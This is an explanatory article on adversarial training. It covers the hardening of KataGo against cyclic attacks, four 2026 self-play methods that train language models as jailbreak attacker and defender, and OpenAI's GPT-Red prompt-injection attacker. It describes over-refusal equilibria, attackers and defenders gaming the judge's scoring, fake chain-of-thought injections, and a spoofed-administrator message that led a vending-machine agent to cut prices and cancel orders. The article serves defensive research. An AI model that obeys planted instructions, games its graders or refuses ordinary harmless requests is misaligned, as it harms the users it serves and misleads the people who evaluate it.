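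The cross-play results could also have misled a designer into thinking that some of the defences had worked. The attackers of rounds 5, 6 and 8 did badly against their own defenders at 16 visits or more, but the ninth attacker beat every defender in the series, even at 4,096 visits. The earlier attackers had probably got stuck refining the first ring that worked a little, and two of them had fairly short training runs. In round 7, the attacker's progress sped up just before the planned end of its run, so the team let it continue. If they had stopped it on schedule, the seventh defender would have looked safer than it was.

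The ninth attacker won 59% of games against the ninth defender at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536, although it had never trained against a defender using more than 512. No defender trained against this attacker, because the experiment ended on the attacker's turn. A tenth defender would probably have learned to beat it, as the previous nine had each learned to beat theirs. The 42% therefore shows that the loop hadn't finished, but not whether more rounds would have secured the program.

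### Attackers from outside the loop

To test the ninth defender against opponents unlike those it had trained with, Tseng and colleagues trained two new attackers that had no access to the defenders of rounds 1 to 8. One, which started from the same early version that had led to the gift attack, won 81% of games at 512 visits. The researchers call it the atari attacker because it leaves many of its own stones in atari, meaning that the opponent could capture them on the next move. The defender could save its ring by capturing some of these stones, but it plays elsewhere.

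The other attacker started from the original cyclic attacker and needed only 211 more GPU-days of training. It passes several times at the start, then builds a ring much like the original attacker's. It won 91% of games at 512 visits.

Both attackers normally searched more than the defender, using 600 visits per move against its 512. This does not fully explain their wins, because they still won between 13% and 29% of games without any search.

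Training the atari attacker took 1,401 GPU-days in total, less than 5% of the 28,296 that Tseng and colleagues count for the ninth defender. But 21,681 of those 28,296 were spent teaching KataGo to play Go. Hardening it, including training all the attackers this required, took about 6,600. The new attack used about a fifth as much compute as the hardening, which is still much less, but the gap is smaller than in the first comparison.

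The nine rounds had helped at high search. At 4,096 visits, the original attacker won 97% of games against KataGo before any hardening, whereas the two new attackers won only 4% and 5% against the ninth defender. There was little sign of progress at low search. After 500 GPU-days, the atari attacker was winning over 60% of games at 256 visits, sooner than the original attacker had learned to beat the unhardened program.

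Even the defender's gain at high visit counts may not be secure. The atari attacker's progress had stalled when the team stopped, but the original attacker had also made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked at high visit counts. The ninth attacker wins 42% of games at 65,536 visits, so the defender still has weaknesses that deep search does not fix, though the loop made them harder to find for an attacker that started elsewhere.

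The ninth defender lost a little strength in ordinary play. With 4,096 visits each, the 2022 network won 66% of its games against this defender, which was still well above human level.

### A different kind of network

Every program in which researchers had found the cyclic weakness used a convolutional network, which builds its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods. Such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that rule might fail when the group closes into a large ring. Vision transformers seemed a promising alternative because they allow distant parts of the board to influence each other directly.

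Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program around a vision transformer for 563 GPU-days. They estimated that it reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. The original cyclic attacker, which had never played against the program, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. The attacker is so weak at ordinary Go that it should have won none. After fine-tuning, the attacker won 78% of games against the program at 65,536 visits.

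In one test, the program misjudged a position only while the ring in it was intact. Tseng and colleagues set up the ring on an 11 by 11 board, in a position that Black was winning. At 512 visits, the program gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. When they changed one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%, which was about right. The small board also makes it less likely that the network had too few layers to process the whole ring, although Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper network would do better.

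The researchers then suspected self-play. A program that plays only against itself faces an opponent that judges positions the same way, so it rarely sees rings under attack and has little chance to learn how dangerous they are. With more self-play training, the transformer and a comparable convolutional network both became stronger players but also more vulnerable to the cyclic attack.

The newest KataGo network in these experiments dates from May 2024. KataGo now uses larger networks and supports transformers, so the win rates above don't apply directly to current versions. But the transformer experiment gives little reason to expect that changing the network type alone removed the weakness.

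### Why each fix covered so little

To a human player, the attacks in all nine rounds are the same trick. The rings vary in size and position, and the stones inside them form different shapes, but a player who can beat one version could almost certainly beat them all. The defenders had to learn the versions more or less one by one. Tseng and colleagues call this a failure to generalise, and they see the lack of diversity in training as a second gap.

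The KataGo developer's comment on the blog post suggests how the two combine. A ring may or may not contain a safe space of its own, may be racing to capture another group before losing its own liberties, and may enclose stones that are alive, dead or undecided, so the number of possible situations is enormous. Ordinary fights between large groups vary just as much, but self-play produces them constantly. Rings are rare, so the network misjudges them in many separate ways. An attacker that finds one or two of these flaws already wins, so its training does not push it to find more.

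Either gap would matter less if the other were closed. A defender that had learned the general idea of a ring would need only a few examples, and one trained against a wide enough range of rings wouldn't need the general idea. We can't tell from the nine-round experiment which gap is easier to close, because each round used a single attacker, trained from the previous one, and all nine used rings. The gift attack came from a different starting point.

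Tseng and colleagues suggest reducing the compute needed to train attackers, so that a defender could face many more of them, or using population methods such as the policy-space response oracles described earlier. They didn't test either. The first idea gets some support from KataGo's training on its attackers' positions, where the second patch took effect faster than the first, but an attacker with a larger ring still got past the second patch.

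### An easy case for the defender

Tseng and colleagues chose Go because a Go program ought to be one of the easier systems to secure. An attacker can only place a stone or pass, whereas someone attacking an image classifier can change thousands of pixel values at once. The rules determine who won, so nobody has to judge whether an attack succeeded. Making an image classifier more robust means giving up some accuracy on ordinary images, but in Go perfect play would be both the strongest and the safest. Both players can see the whole board, so a perfect player would not need to randomise or keep anything secret. The defending programs were also far better than humans at Go, and the researchers knew in advance which class of attack they most needed to stop.

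The experiments did favour the attacker in one respect, because it could query a frozen copy of the network without limit and train against it for weeks while the defender never changed. Anyone can do this to a program whose networks are free to download. A company that runs its system on its own servers can limit queries, watch for suspicious patterns and update the system while an attacker is still learning. Tseng and colleagues list defences that adapt during an attack among the options for future work.

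## How are language models trained as attacker and defender?

Researchers who train language models against each other add a third model, the judge, to score each exchange, because no rules like those of Go determine whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. The attacker writes jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to give help its developers trained it to refuse. The defender has to refuse them and still answer harmless requests.

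Four methods described in papers from 2026 all repeat much the same round:

1. Draw a seed from a fixed list. A seed is a plainly worded request, either harmful or harmless.
2. The attacker rewrites the seed. It disguises a harmful request, or makes a harmless one look suspicious without changing what it asks for.
3. The defender sees only the rewritten prompt and replies.
4. The judge scores the exchange.
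5. Reinforcement learning adjusts both sides so that text that scored well becomes more likely.

The experiments used open models with 3 to 14 billion weights, from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 families. These models date from 2024 and are far weaker than today's leading chatbots.

### One model in both roles

In Self-RedTeam, a single set of weights plays both attacker and defender (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*). Training starts from 26,000 seed prompts, half of them harmful. The attacker rewrites half of the harmful prompts and half of the harmless ones. The rest go to the defender unchanged, so it also practises on plain requests. Each role first writes out its reasoning, which its opponent never sees and the judge doesn't score.

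The judge is a classifier called WildGuard. It answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal. The defender gains a fixed amount for a harmless reply and loses it for a harmful one. It gains a second amount for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, and loses it for doing the opposite. If both amounts are 1, the defender's totals are:

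| | Refuses | Answers harmlessly | Answers harmfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| Harmless prompt | 0 | +2 | 0 |

The attacker receives the negative of each entry, so this part of the game is zero-sum. The attacker gains by extracting a harmful answer or provoking a needless refusal. Two other reward terms are not zero-sum. Both roles earn a reward for separating their reasoning from their answer in the required format, and the attacker earns one if the judge puts the rewritten prompt in the same class as the seed.

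The program then works out how much better or worse each piece of text did than expected. For role $P$, the advantage at token $t$ (a token is a word or part of one) is

$$A_{P,t}=R_P-\beta\sum_{i\ge t}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{P,i}\mid y_{P,<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{P,i}\mid y_{P,<i})}.$$

$R_P$ is the role's total reward. The sum penalizes drift from the original model by comparing the probabilities that the current model $\pi_\theta$ and the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ give each remaining token. Liu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.01. The program subtracts the role's average advantage from each advantage, divides by the standard deviation, and makes tokens with a positive result more likely.

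Liu and colleagues found it critical to average rewards separately for each role. If the defender wins nearly every exchange, almost all its rewards are high and the attacker's are low. Training against a pooled average would then discourage nearly everything the attacker writes, including its best attempts. With separate averages, the program compares attacks only with other attacks.

### Self-play against a fixed set of attacks

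Liu and colleagues compared self-play with training the defender on a fixed collection of attacks. In both cases they mixed in ordinary training on the original model's answers to harmless requests to preserve its conversational quality. The table gives their results for the 14-billion-weight Qwen model.

| Measure | Original | Fixed attacks | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
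| Attack success, HarmBench | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| Harmless requests answered, XSTest | 95.6% | 96.9% | 96.3% |
| Wins against GPT-4o, AlpacaEval 2 | 36.9% | 35.5% | 38.1% |

Attack success here is the share of disguised harmful prompts in each collection that got past the model. XSTest contains harmless requests that look suspicious, and AlpacaEval 2 measures the quality of ordinary answers. Self-play beat fixed attacks on most of the safety tests. Its training started from plain requests in WildJailbreak, so the test in the first row is fairly close to its training data.

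Self-play without the ordinary training cut attack success on WildJailbreak further, to 27.2%, but the AlpacaEval score fell to 21.0%. Hidden reasoning made little difference to this model but mattered much more for the 8-billion-weight Llama model, which answered 93.6% of disguised harmless requests with the full method and only 52.8% when trained without hidden reasoning.

The attacker also used more varied tactics when the defender was learning. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3% of the attacks ended up using a single tactic, an example of the mode collapse that Goodfellow and colleagues had warned about in image generators. When both learned through self-play, no tactic made up more than 30% of attacks. But the attacks were still only as varied as an even mix of 4.6 tactics, out of 35 in the classification.

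### A proof that the defender is safe at equilibrium

Liu and colleagues prove that a defender at a Nash equilibrium gives a safe reply to every prompt. Their proof uses a simplified reward between −1 and 1. An unsafe reply scores −1, a safe reply scores at least 0, and a refusal scores exactly 0 whatever the prompt.

Suppose the two sides are at an equilibrium, but some prompt still gets an unsafe reply. If the attacker sent that prompt every time, the defender would always get −1. At an equilibrium the attacker can't gain by switching, so the defender's average must already be −1. But the defender could get 0 by refusing everything, so it would gain by switching. This contradicts the equilibrium, so no such prompt exists. The argument applies to every prompt the attacker could send, including ones it never sends.

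The proof doesn't show that training reaches an equilibrium, and the general theory doesn't guarantee it for neural networks. An answer also counts as "safe" whenever the judge scores it 0 or more, so a defender can be at equilibrium while giving a harmful answer that the judge mistakes for a harmless one. The guarantee doesn't cover prompts that the attacker isn't allowed to send, such as attacks spread over a long conversation.

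The training reward also differs from the one in the proof. With equal weights, a harmful answer to a prompt that the judge considers harmless scores 0, the same as a refusal. Liu and colleagues treat the extra reward terms for format and faithfulness as constraints on what each side may do. The theorem then applies exactly only if the penalty for breaking a constraint is unlimited.

The proof also has a gap if the defender chooses its replies at random, as language models usually do. Suppose a prompt gets an unsafe reply one time in ten and a helpful reply worth 0.5 the other nine times. The average is 0.35, which is above 0, so the proof doesn't rule out the unsafe replies.

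### Always refusing can be an equilibrium too

A defender that refuses everything is safe but useless. *The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a defender can still be at equilibrium in the simplified game. Suppose the attacker sends only prompts for which no safe answer scores above 0. The defender cannot do better than refuse, and the attacker cannot lower a refusing defender's score below 0, so neither side gains by changing strategy.

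An ideal defender that refuses harmful prompts and answers harmless ones well is at equilibrium against the same attacker. Both defenders have an exploitability of zero, because the attacker can hold either one's payoff to 0 but no lower. A designer therefore can't tell from exploitability which one training has produced.

This objection applies less directly to Self-RedTeam's actual training. Half of the seeds are harmless, and the attacker loses reward if it turns them into harmful prompts. A defender that refused those prompts would score 0 on each instead of 2, so it would gain by learning to answer. Some over-refusal still occurred. When Liu and colleagues also trained a version of Llama whose safety training had been removed, the share of disguised harmless requests it answered fell from 99.2% to 80.6%.

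A stricter kind of equilibrium closes part of the gap. Wen, He and colleagues (2026) note in *MAGIC* that the attacker moves first and the defender replies after reading the prompt. They therefore use a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the defender gives a best reply to every possible prompt, not just those the attacker sends. A refusal scores at least 0, so every best reply does too. In this equilibrium the defender never gives a worse reply, which rules out the one-in-ten case.

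A defender that always refuses also fails this test when a helpful answer to a harmless prompt scores higher than a refusal. But the result assumes a correct judge, and the defender sees only a sample of prompts during training. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that computing such an equilibrium is generally intractable for large language models.

### What happens when the two roles share weights

In Self-RedTeam, every lesson for the attacker also changes the defender. Let $g_A$ be the direction in which the attacker's update moves the weights, and $g_D$ the direction of the defender's. If the attacker takes a small step $\eta g_A$, the defender's expected reward on the same prompts changes by about

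$$\eta\, g_A\cdot g_D .$$

When one model plays both attacker and defender with shared weights, training it in one role also changes how well it performs in the other against an unchanged opponent. For small gradient steps with the same learning rate, this change is the same in both directions and is proportional to the inner product of the two roles' gradients. Practising one role therefore improves the other if the inner product is positive and reverses some of its progress if the inner product is negative. The effect disappears if the attacker and defender have separate weights.

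La Malfa and colleagues argue that sharing weights with the defender weakens the attacker. When a jailbreak succeeds, one part of the update reinforces the attack while the other counteracts the weakness behind it. They expect the model to settle into a compromise that is poor at both roles. The formula doesn't show that this must happen, because the sign of the inner product depends on the model and the data.

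To keep the attacker and defender from affecting each other through shared weights, Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play freezes the original model and gives each role its own adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the frozen ones. For the 14-billion-weight model, the largest adapters add about 2% more weights. The two roles still affect each other through the prompts and replies they exchange.

La Malfa and colleagues tested the attackers on 100 harmful requests, with GPT-5.4 judging whether the target gave substantial harmful help.

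| Attacker | Target | Success, 3 billion weights | Success, 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | Original model | 18% | 9% |
| Separate adapters | Original model | 35% | 24% |
| Self-RedTeam | Separate-adapter defender | 6% | 6% |
| Separate adapters | Self-RedTeam defender | 17% | 18% |

The tests on the original model are the clearest evidence that separate adapters produce stronger attackers, because both attackers faced the same target. In the cross-play tests, both the attacker and the defender differ between the two rows, so the gap of 11 or 12 points could come from a stronger attacker, a weaker defender or both.

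Stronger attackers did not always produce safer defenders. With 3 billion weights, HarmBench attacks succeeded 8.8% of the time against the separate-adapter defender, compared with 15.6% for Self-RedTeam. The two tied with 7 billion weights. With 14 billion, Self-RedTeam did better, at 5.6% compared with 9.3%. Coupling may therefore matter less in larger models, but three sizes from one family are not enough to establish a trend. Adapter training also failed in some runs, leaving a model that wrote only nonsense.

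Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) raise another objection to sharing weights in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*. The designer releases the shared model, but a model that will write harmful attacks when given the right instructions is unsafe to deploy.

### Separate models that take turns

MAGIC uses two complete models and trains them alternately. A safety-trained model makes a poor attacker at first because it often refuses to rewrite harmful requests. Wen and colleagues therefore start by training the attacker on examples of 20 rewriting strategies, with reasoning written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

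They then freeze the attacker and train the defender. The defender writes several replies to each attack, and the program reinforces those that score above the group's average. Next they freeze the defender and train the attacker the same way, comparing several rewrites of one seed. The core reward resembles Self-RedTeam's. The defender earns points for harmlessness and for refusing only when appropriate, and the attacker receives the negative of that reward. Only the attacker writes hidden reasoning, because requiring it from the defender made the defender less capable in general.

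On the 7-billion-weight Qwen model, attack success on disguised HarmBench prompts fell from 36.3% to 5.5%, compared with 23.7% for Self-RedTeam in the same tests. The model still answered 96.8% of disguised harmless requests and kept nearly all of its AlpacaEval score. On the 14-billion-weight model, attack success fell to 1.3%, but the AlpacaEval score dropped from 38.1% to 31.0%. The Llama comparison is less reliable because Wen and colleagues copied Self-RedTeam's Llama results from the original paper, which used a different judge.

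They also played attackers and defenders from different stages of training against each other on 320 HarmBench prompts. The attacker improved early on, but the adapting defender became harder and harder to beat. Wen and colleagues interpret this as the game reaching an equilibrium, but, as in the Go experiment, the attacker may instead have stopped finding the attacks that would work.

### Separate models and preferences

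AdvGame, the method of Paulus and colleagues, trains the attacker and defender together instead of in turns. For each seed, the attacker writes two versions of the prompt, and the defender writes two replies to each. The judge compares texts instead of scoring them. It picks the better reply to each prompt, then uses the winning replies to pick the better prompt. Training makes each model more likely to produce its winning texts and less likely to produce its losing ones.

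Paulus and colleagues deliberately make the game non-zero-sum by giving the attacker its own goal, rather than the opposite of the defender's. On a harmful seed, the attacker must make the defender comply, and on a harmless one, it must make the defender avoid answering. In a zero-sum game, the attacker could win by making the defender write gibberish, which is neither a good refusal nor a helpful answer. Here gibberish doesn't count as a win, because it neither complies with a harmful request nor avoids answering a harmless one.

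Both models also pay a penalty for drifting from their starting points. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the original probability of reply $y$ to prompt $x$, and $R$ is the reward, the best defender has

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R/\beta}.$$

Each prompt has only one such solution, and the attacker then has only one best response, so the idealised game has a single equilibrium. But the defender at this equilibrium can still produce any harmful reply that the original model could. With $\beta=0.1$, the value used in the experiments, a harmful reply that scores 1 point less than a safe one becomes about 22,000 times less likely relative to the safe one.

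During training, both models generate text using a running average of their recent weights, which smooths out sudden changes. Without this averaging, attack success on WildJailbreak was 49.5% instead of 8.5%, a larger difference than any of the changes to the attacker or the judge produced.

Attack success against the 7-billion-weight Qwen model fell from 31.6% to 4.7% on HarmBench. The model's score on Arena-Hard, a test of answers to difficult requests, rose from 55.5 to 61.3, while its AlpacaEval score fell slightly. The Llama model also became safer on most tests, but it answered only 69.9% of WildJailbreak's disguised harmless requests, down from 98.8% before training. Self-RedTeam's Llama model answered 72.8% of them in the same tests.

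### How much does a learning attacker add?

Paulus and colleagues repeated their training with an attacker that learned only to follow the output format. Attacks succeeded 16.6% of the time on WildJailbreak, compared with 8.5% under the full method, and 5.1% of the time on HarmBench, compared with 4.7%. Most of the improvement over the original model therefore didn't depend on the attacker learning to jailbreak.

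The same test gave a different result in MAGIC. When Wen and colleagues froze the attacker after its initial training, 12.7% of WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against the defender, compared with 19.8% under the full method. But the defender answered 81.2% of XSTest's harmless requests instead of 94.5%, and its AlpacaEval score was about ten points lower. They also trained a defender on plain requests alone, without an attacker. The attack success rate was again 12.7%, but this defender answered only 49.6% of disguised harmless requests.

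A learning attacker helped the defender in both methods, but in MAGIC it helped by reducing over-refusal. MAGIC's attacks include harmless requests that look harmful, so the defender can't do well by refusing every request that seems suspicious. A designer who measured only attack success would have concluded that the learning attacker made MAGIC worse.

### How either side can exploit the judge

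The judge's labels stand in for actual harm, so either side can raise its score by exploiting the judge's mistakes or the way the program combines the labels.

An attacker can change what the seed asks for. In MAGIC, the reward for refusing depends on whether the original seed was harmful, so if the attacker turns a harmful seed into a harmless request, the defender loses points for correctly answering it. The reward as written has no term to prevent this. Self-RedTeam rewards the attacker for keeping the seed's class, but this didn't fully work when the attacker trained against a fixed defender, and the attacker became markedly less faithful to the seeds. AdvGame is stricter, because an unfaithful rewrite always loses to a faithful one and the defender never trains on unfaithful rewrites.

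If a judge checks only for harm, a defender can exploit it by refusing everything. All four methods counter this by including harmless requests and rewarding good answers to them. It is harder to prevent a defender from learning phrases or styles that the judge wrongly prefers. Paulus and colleagues argue that a judge comparing two replies is harder to fool than one scoring each reply separately, because scores are difficult to keep consistent across topics. When they switched to separate scores, the rewards on held-out prompts looked better, but attack success on WildJailbreak rose from 8.5% to 30.8%. The two runs used different judges to compute those rewards, so only the increase in attack success supports their argument.

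Another safeguard is to score the trained defender with a different judge from the one used in training. Liu and colleagues trained one version of Self-RedTeam with Qwen3Guard as the judge and scored it with WildGuard, and it still improved on the original model. The defender is therefore unlikely to have merely learned the quirks of one classifier, though two classifiers can make the same mistakes. Wen and colleagues used Qwen3Guard for both training and their main evaluation, so those results need more caution. They used GPT-4o to judge the outside attacks on HarmBench.

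### Why the papers' scores are hard to compare

All four papers tested the 7-billion-weight Qwen model on WildJailbreak's disguised harmful prompts and included Self-RedTeam, but they report widely different attack success rates.

| Paper | Original model | Self-RedTeam | Paper's own method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 86.4% | 48.9% | Self-RedTeam |
| La Malfa and colleagues | 89.7% | 72.6% | 75.6% |
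| Paulus and colleagues | 69.6% | 41.1% | 8.5% |
| Wen and colleagues | 70.1% | 44.2% | 19.8% |

Some of the variation comes from using different judges. Paulus and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether each reply was harmful, while Wen and colleagues used Qwen3Guard. But Liu and colleagues and La Malfa and colleagues used the same evaluation software, and their results for Self-RedTeam still differ by nearly 24 points. Comparisons within a row are therefore much more reliable than comparisons between rows. AdvGame's 8.5% doesn't establish that it is safer than MAGIC at 19.8%, because neither paper tested the other's model.

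### Tests with attackers from outside the training run

Benchmarks such as WildJailbreak contain fixed prompts. Three of the papers also used attack programs that adapt to the target model. PAIR has a language model revise its prompt after each reply, and TAP explores a branching tree of revisions. GCG uses the target's gradients to find text, often unreadable, to add to the prompt. AutoDAN evolves prompts over many generations, and X-Teaming plans an attack across several turns of conversation. The table gives their success rates against the 7-billion-parameter Qwen models.

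| Attack | Paper | Original | Self-RedTeam | Paper's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Liu and colleagues | 30.5% | 18.5% | Self-RedTeam |
| PAIR | Paulus and colleagues | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% |
| PAIR | Wen and colleagues | 44.4% | 31.9% | 25.3% |
| TAP | Paulus and colleagues | 48.8% | 40.3% | 10.0% |
| TAP | Wen and colleagues | 63.8% | 40.0% | 35.6% |
| GCG | Paulus and colleagues | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% |
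| GCG | Wen and colleagues | 43.9% | 22.5% | 11.3% |
| AutoDAN | Liu and colleagues | 55.5% | 33.6% | Self-RedTeam |
| AutoDAN | Wen and colleagues | 47.8% | 30.3% | 24.4% |
| X-Teaming | Liu and colleagues | 88.0% | 80.0% | Self-RedTeam |
| X-Teaming | Wen and colleagues | 94.9% | 89.9% | 85.4% |

Every trained defender did better than the original model against every attack, so the training helped against more than the defenders' own attackers. Attack success rates are still high, however. Against MAGIC's defender, HarmBench's precomputed attacks succeed 5.5% of the time, but the four attacks in the table that revise single prompts succeed between 11% and 36% of the time, and AutoDAN-Turbo, a newer version of AutoDAN, succeeds 54.7% of the time. None of the defenders offers much protection against X-Teaming, which MAGIC's test counts as successful if any of ten strategies works.

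Paulus and colleagues trained AdvGame's defender only against attacks that people can read. This fits its result against GCG, which produces unreadable prompts and is the one attack in their tests where their Qwen defender did slightly worse than Self-RedTeam. They suggest handling unreadable prompts with a separate filter.

La Malfa and colleagues' cross-play also used attackers from another training run, but those attackers had not trained against the defenders they faced. PAIR, TAP and GCG adapt to their target but start a new search for each harmful request. The new attackers that beat the ninth Go defender had trained against the finished defender and carried what they learned from one game to the next. A comparable test for language models would freeze the finished model and use reinforcement learning to train a new attacker against it.

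## What did OpenAI's production-scale loop achieve?

The four methods just described trained small open models. In July 2026, OpenAI published a much larger loop, whose attacker helped train GPT-5.6, a model in public use. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe this attacker, a language model also called GPT-Red. Training it took about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models, and they call it the largest documented safety training run.

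GPT-Red mainly looks for prompt injections. In an indirect injection, someone plants instructions in material that a model reads while it works, such as an email or a web page. This is especially dangerous for agents, which are models that can use tools, because an agent that follows the planted text may send out or delete files. In a direct injection, the user types the attack, trying to override instructions from the company that built the product. OpenAI trains its models to rank instructions by source and to give text from tools the lowest rank.

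### Earlier loops at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

In December 2025, OpenAI retrained the agent in its ChatGPT Atlas web browser after its automated red-teaming found a new class of prompt injection. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, reported that OpenAI still thought some of these attacks were probably here to stay.

Anthropic and Google have also published work on training and testing models against attacks. Wallace and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example of the usual method, which rewards a model for resisting attacks written by people, produced by an untrained attacker model or collected from real use. They argue that these sets of attacks are too small, so a model learns their patterns and stays vulnerable to an attacker who adapts. They group Google's 2025 study on defending Gemini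 with work that either prompts an attacker model without training it or trains one on narrow goals in a few settings. These brief descriptions come from a competitor and don't show whose models resist attacks best.

### What the attacker may change

While the defender works on a task, GPT-Red can rewrite a single tool response, such as one search result or the body of one email, or edit a small set of ordinary files. It cannot edit privileged files, such as the one that holds the user's standing instructions. It usually receives the user's latest message and the original text where its own will go.

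GPT-Red can also test a draft attack before committing to it. One of its tools runs the defender on the draft, then returns a record of what the defender did, feedback from judge models and often the probabilities the defender gave to each token. Outside attackers can rarely see this much of a commercial system. GPT-Red can also write programs that test many variants at once, and in one example it found a secret number by narrowing the range with repeated queries.

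Wallace and colleagues gave an untrained attacker a fixed number of queries. It broke more test cases when it revised its attack after each reply than when it made the same number of independent attempts, and the advantage was clearest when it had many queries.

The researchers build the scenarios from OpenAI's ordinary training tasks, such as searching the web, reading a calendar or fixing code, by adding a point where the attacker can insert text. As OpenAI adds new training tasks, it can turn them into attack scenarios too. In some scenarios the attacker must submit an image, such as an altered receipt, instead of text. If the image replaces an original, it must keep the facts that the defender needs for its task.

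### One round of training

GPT-Red and its defenders learn at the same time. A round has five steps.

1. The program picks a task, a defender and a place for the attack, and gives the attacker a goal, such as sending simulated private data to an outsider.
2. The attacker drafts an attack, tests it on the defender and submits a final version. The program discards the practice runs.
3. Automatic checks, some of them by language models, decide whether the attack obeys the threat model. An invalid attack earns nothing.
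4. The program inserts the attack, and the defender continues its task from that point.
5. The program scores both sides and updates them by reinforcement learning.

For indirect injections, the rewards work like this:

| What the defender does | Attacker rewarded? | Defender rewarded? |
|---|---|---|
| Carries out the planted instruction | Yes | No |
| Ignores it and completes the task | No | Yes |
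| Ignores it but fails the task | No | No |

Both sides can lose, so the game is not zero-sum. The defender gains nothing by abandoning its task whenever it sees something suspicious, nor does the attacker by merely confusing the defender. For direct injections, however, the rewards are often symmetric. A program checks whether the defender kept a rule, such as never revealing a PIN. The defender wins if it did, and otherwise the attacker wins.

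The attackers exploited mistakes in the scoring as well as in the defender. One defender had instructions not to use special symbols. The attacker's prompt requested a reply in Chinese, and the checking program counted that reply as a violation. Wallace and colleagues write that their attackers commonly exploit ambiguous cases like this. In jailbreak scenarios, the checks reject requests that already contain the harmful material and ask only for something like a translation, because the answer would give the user no new information.

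### How the two sides changed during training

Wallace and colleagues studied these dynamics in smaller, controlled runs, separate from the training of GPT-Red. These runs used only direct injections. The defender started as one of the smaller GPT-5 models, and the attacker started as an internal model that OpenAI had trained to be helpful but not to refuse harmful requests.

The attacker's success rate fell whenever the defender learned to resist the current kind of attack, then recovered when the attacker found another. Early attacks claimed to replace the previous instructions. Later, the attacker discovered what the paper calls fake chain-of-thought attacks. In these, the planted text resembles the defender's private reasoning, and the defender acts on it as if it had reached the conclusion itself.

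A success rate could also keep recovering because the two sides are cycling through the same strategies, so Wallace and colleagues tested attackers and defenders from different stages against each other. Later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones at breaking every defender. The defenders' resistance to held-out attacks also rose fairly steadily. It rose faster and ended higher than when a defender trained against an attacker that didn't learn, even one that could practise with the query tool. This is good evidence against a simple cycle. But the Go programs also improved in this kind of test, and their last defender still lost to attackers from outside the loop.

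The number of defenders affected the variety of attacks. In early runs with one defender, the attacker often narrowed to a few kinds of attack, a problem called mode collapse. This was more likely when only the attacker learned, and the attacker became good at beating the defender it trained against but worse against others. With many defenders, each robust to different attacks, the attacker could get more reward by probing for the weakness of the one it faced.

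Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine fixed defenders, then replayed each successful attack against the other eight. Some of the attacks failed on other models, which shows that the attacker had tailored them to their targets and had not learned just one universal trick. It could still have missed whole classes of attack that would have worked on all nine defenders.

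### GPT-Red against people and working agents

For the full run, Wallace and colleagues started GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and trained it on all the scenarios against GPT-5.5 itself and a range of earlier OpenAI models. They mixed in ordinary training so it would keep its general abilities. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that the finished attacker could break nearly every model it faced. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases, which avoids Paulus and colleagues' objection to Self-RedTeam.

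In a replica of a 2025 public competition in indirect prompt injection, GPT-Red found a successful attack against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human red-teamers. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios or goals.

Part of this 71-point gap comes from the query tool. GPT-5.5, with no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the people when it wrote a single attack without querying the target, and much better when it could query the target and revise. GPT-Red did better still, so its training also contributed. Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red isn't better than people at everything, because people may find scenarios or classes of attack that it doesn't consider.

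OpenAI also tested GPT-Red on a working vending machine in its office, run by an AI agent from Andon Labs. GPT-Red had a description of the agent and a simulation to practise on, but not full knowledge of the underlying model and software. It then sent the real agent a message with false details that made it appear to come from a trusted administrator. The attack succeeded in cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, having the agent order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelling another customer's order. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, and tests of new safeguards were under way when it published the results.

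A third test used a coding agent based on GPT-5.4 mini and ten tasks in which the attacker tried to extract private data. GPT-Red and the untrained GPT-5.5 made similar progress on the easier tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks on the harder ones. The researchers ran each attacker three times, so the result doesn't depend on a single run, but the test covered only ten tasks and one agent.

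### Using the attacks to train GPT-5.6

OpenAI finished training the attacker, GPT-Red, before using it to generate prompt injections for GPT-5.6's training. Attacker and defender learn simultaneously within the run that produces GPT-Red, but the production models improve in slow alternating rounds. OpenAI trained earlier production models against weaker versions of the attacker, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper and GPT-5.3 according to the announcement.

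The tests of GPT-5.6 differ in where the attacks came from and what they count.

| Test | Source of the attacks | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Replica of the 2025 competition | GPT-Red, querying its target | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Original attacks from that competition | People | None succeeded |
| Direct injections | GPT-Red | 0.05% succeeded |
| Fake chain-of-thought attacks | An attacker that specialised in them | Resisted 95.9%, up from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |
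| Held-out strong attacks and new tasks | GPT-Red | Resisted between just over 50% and 89% |

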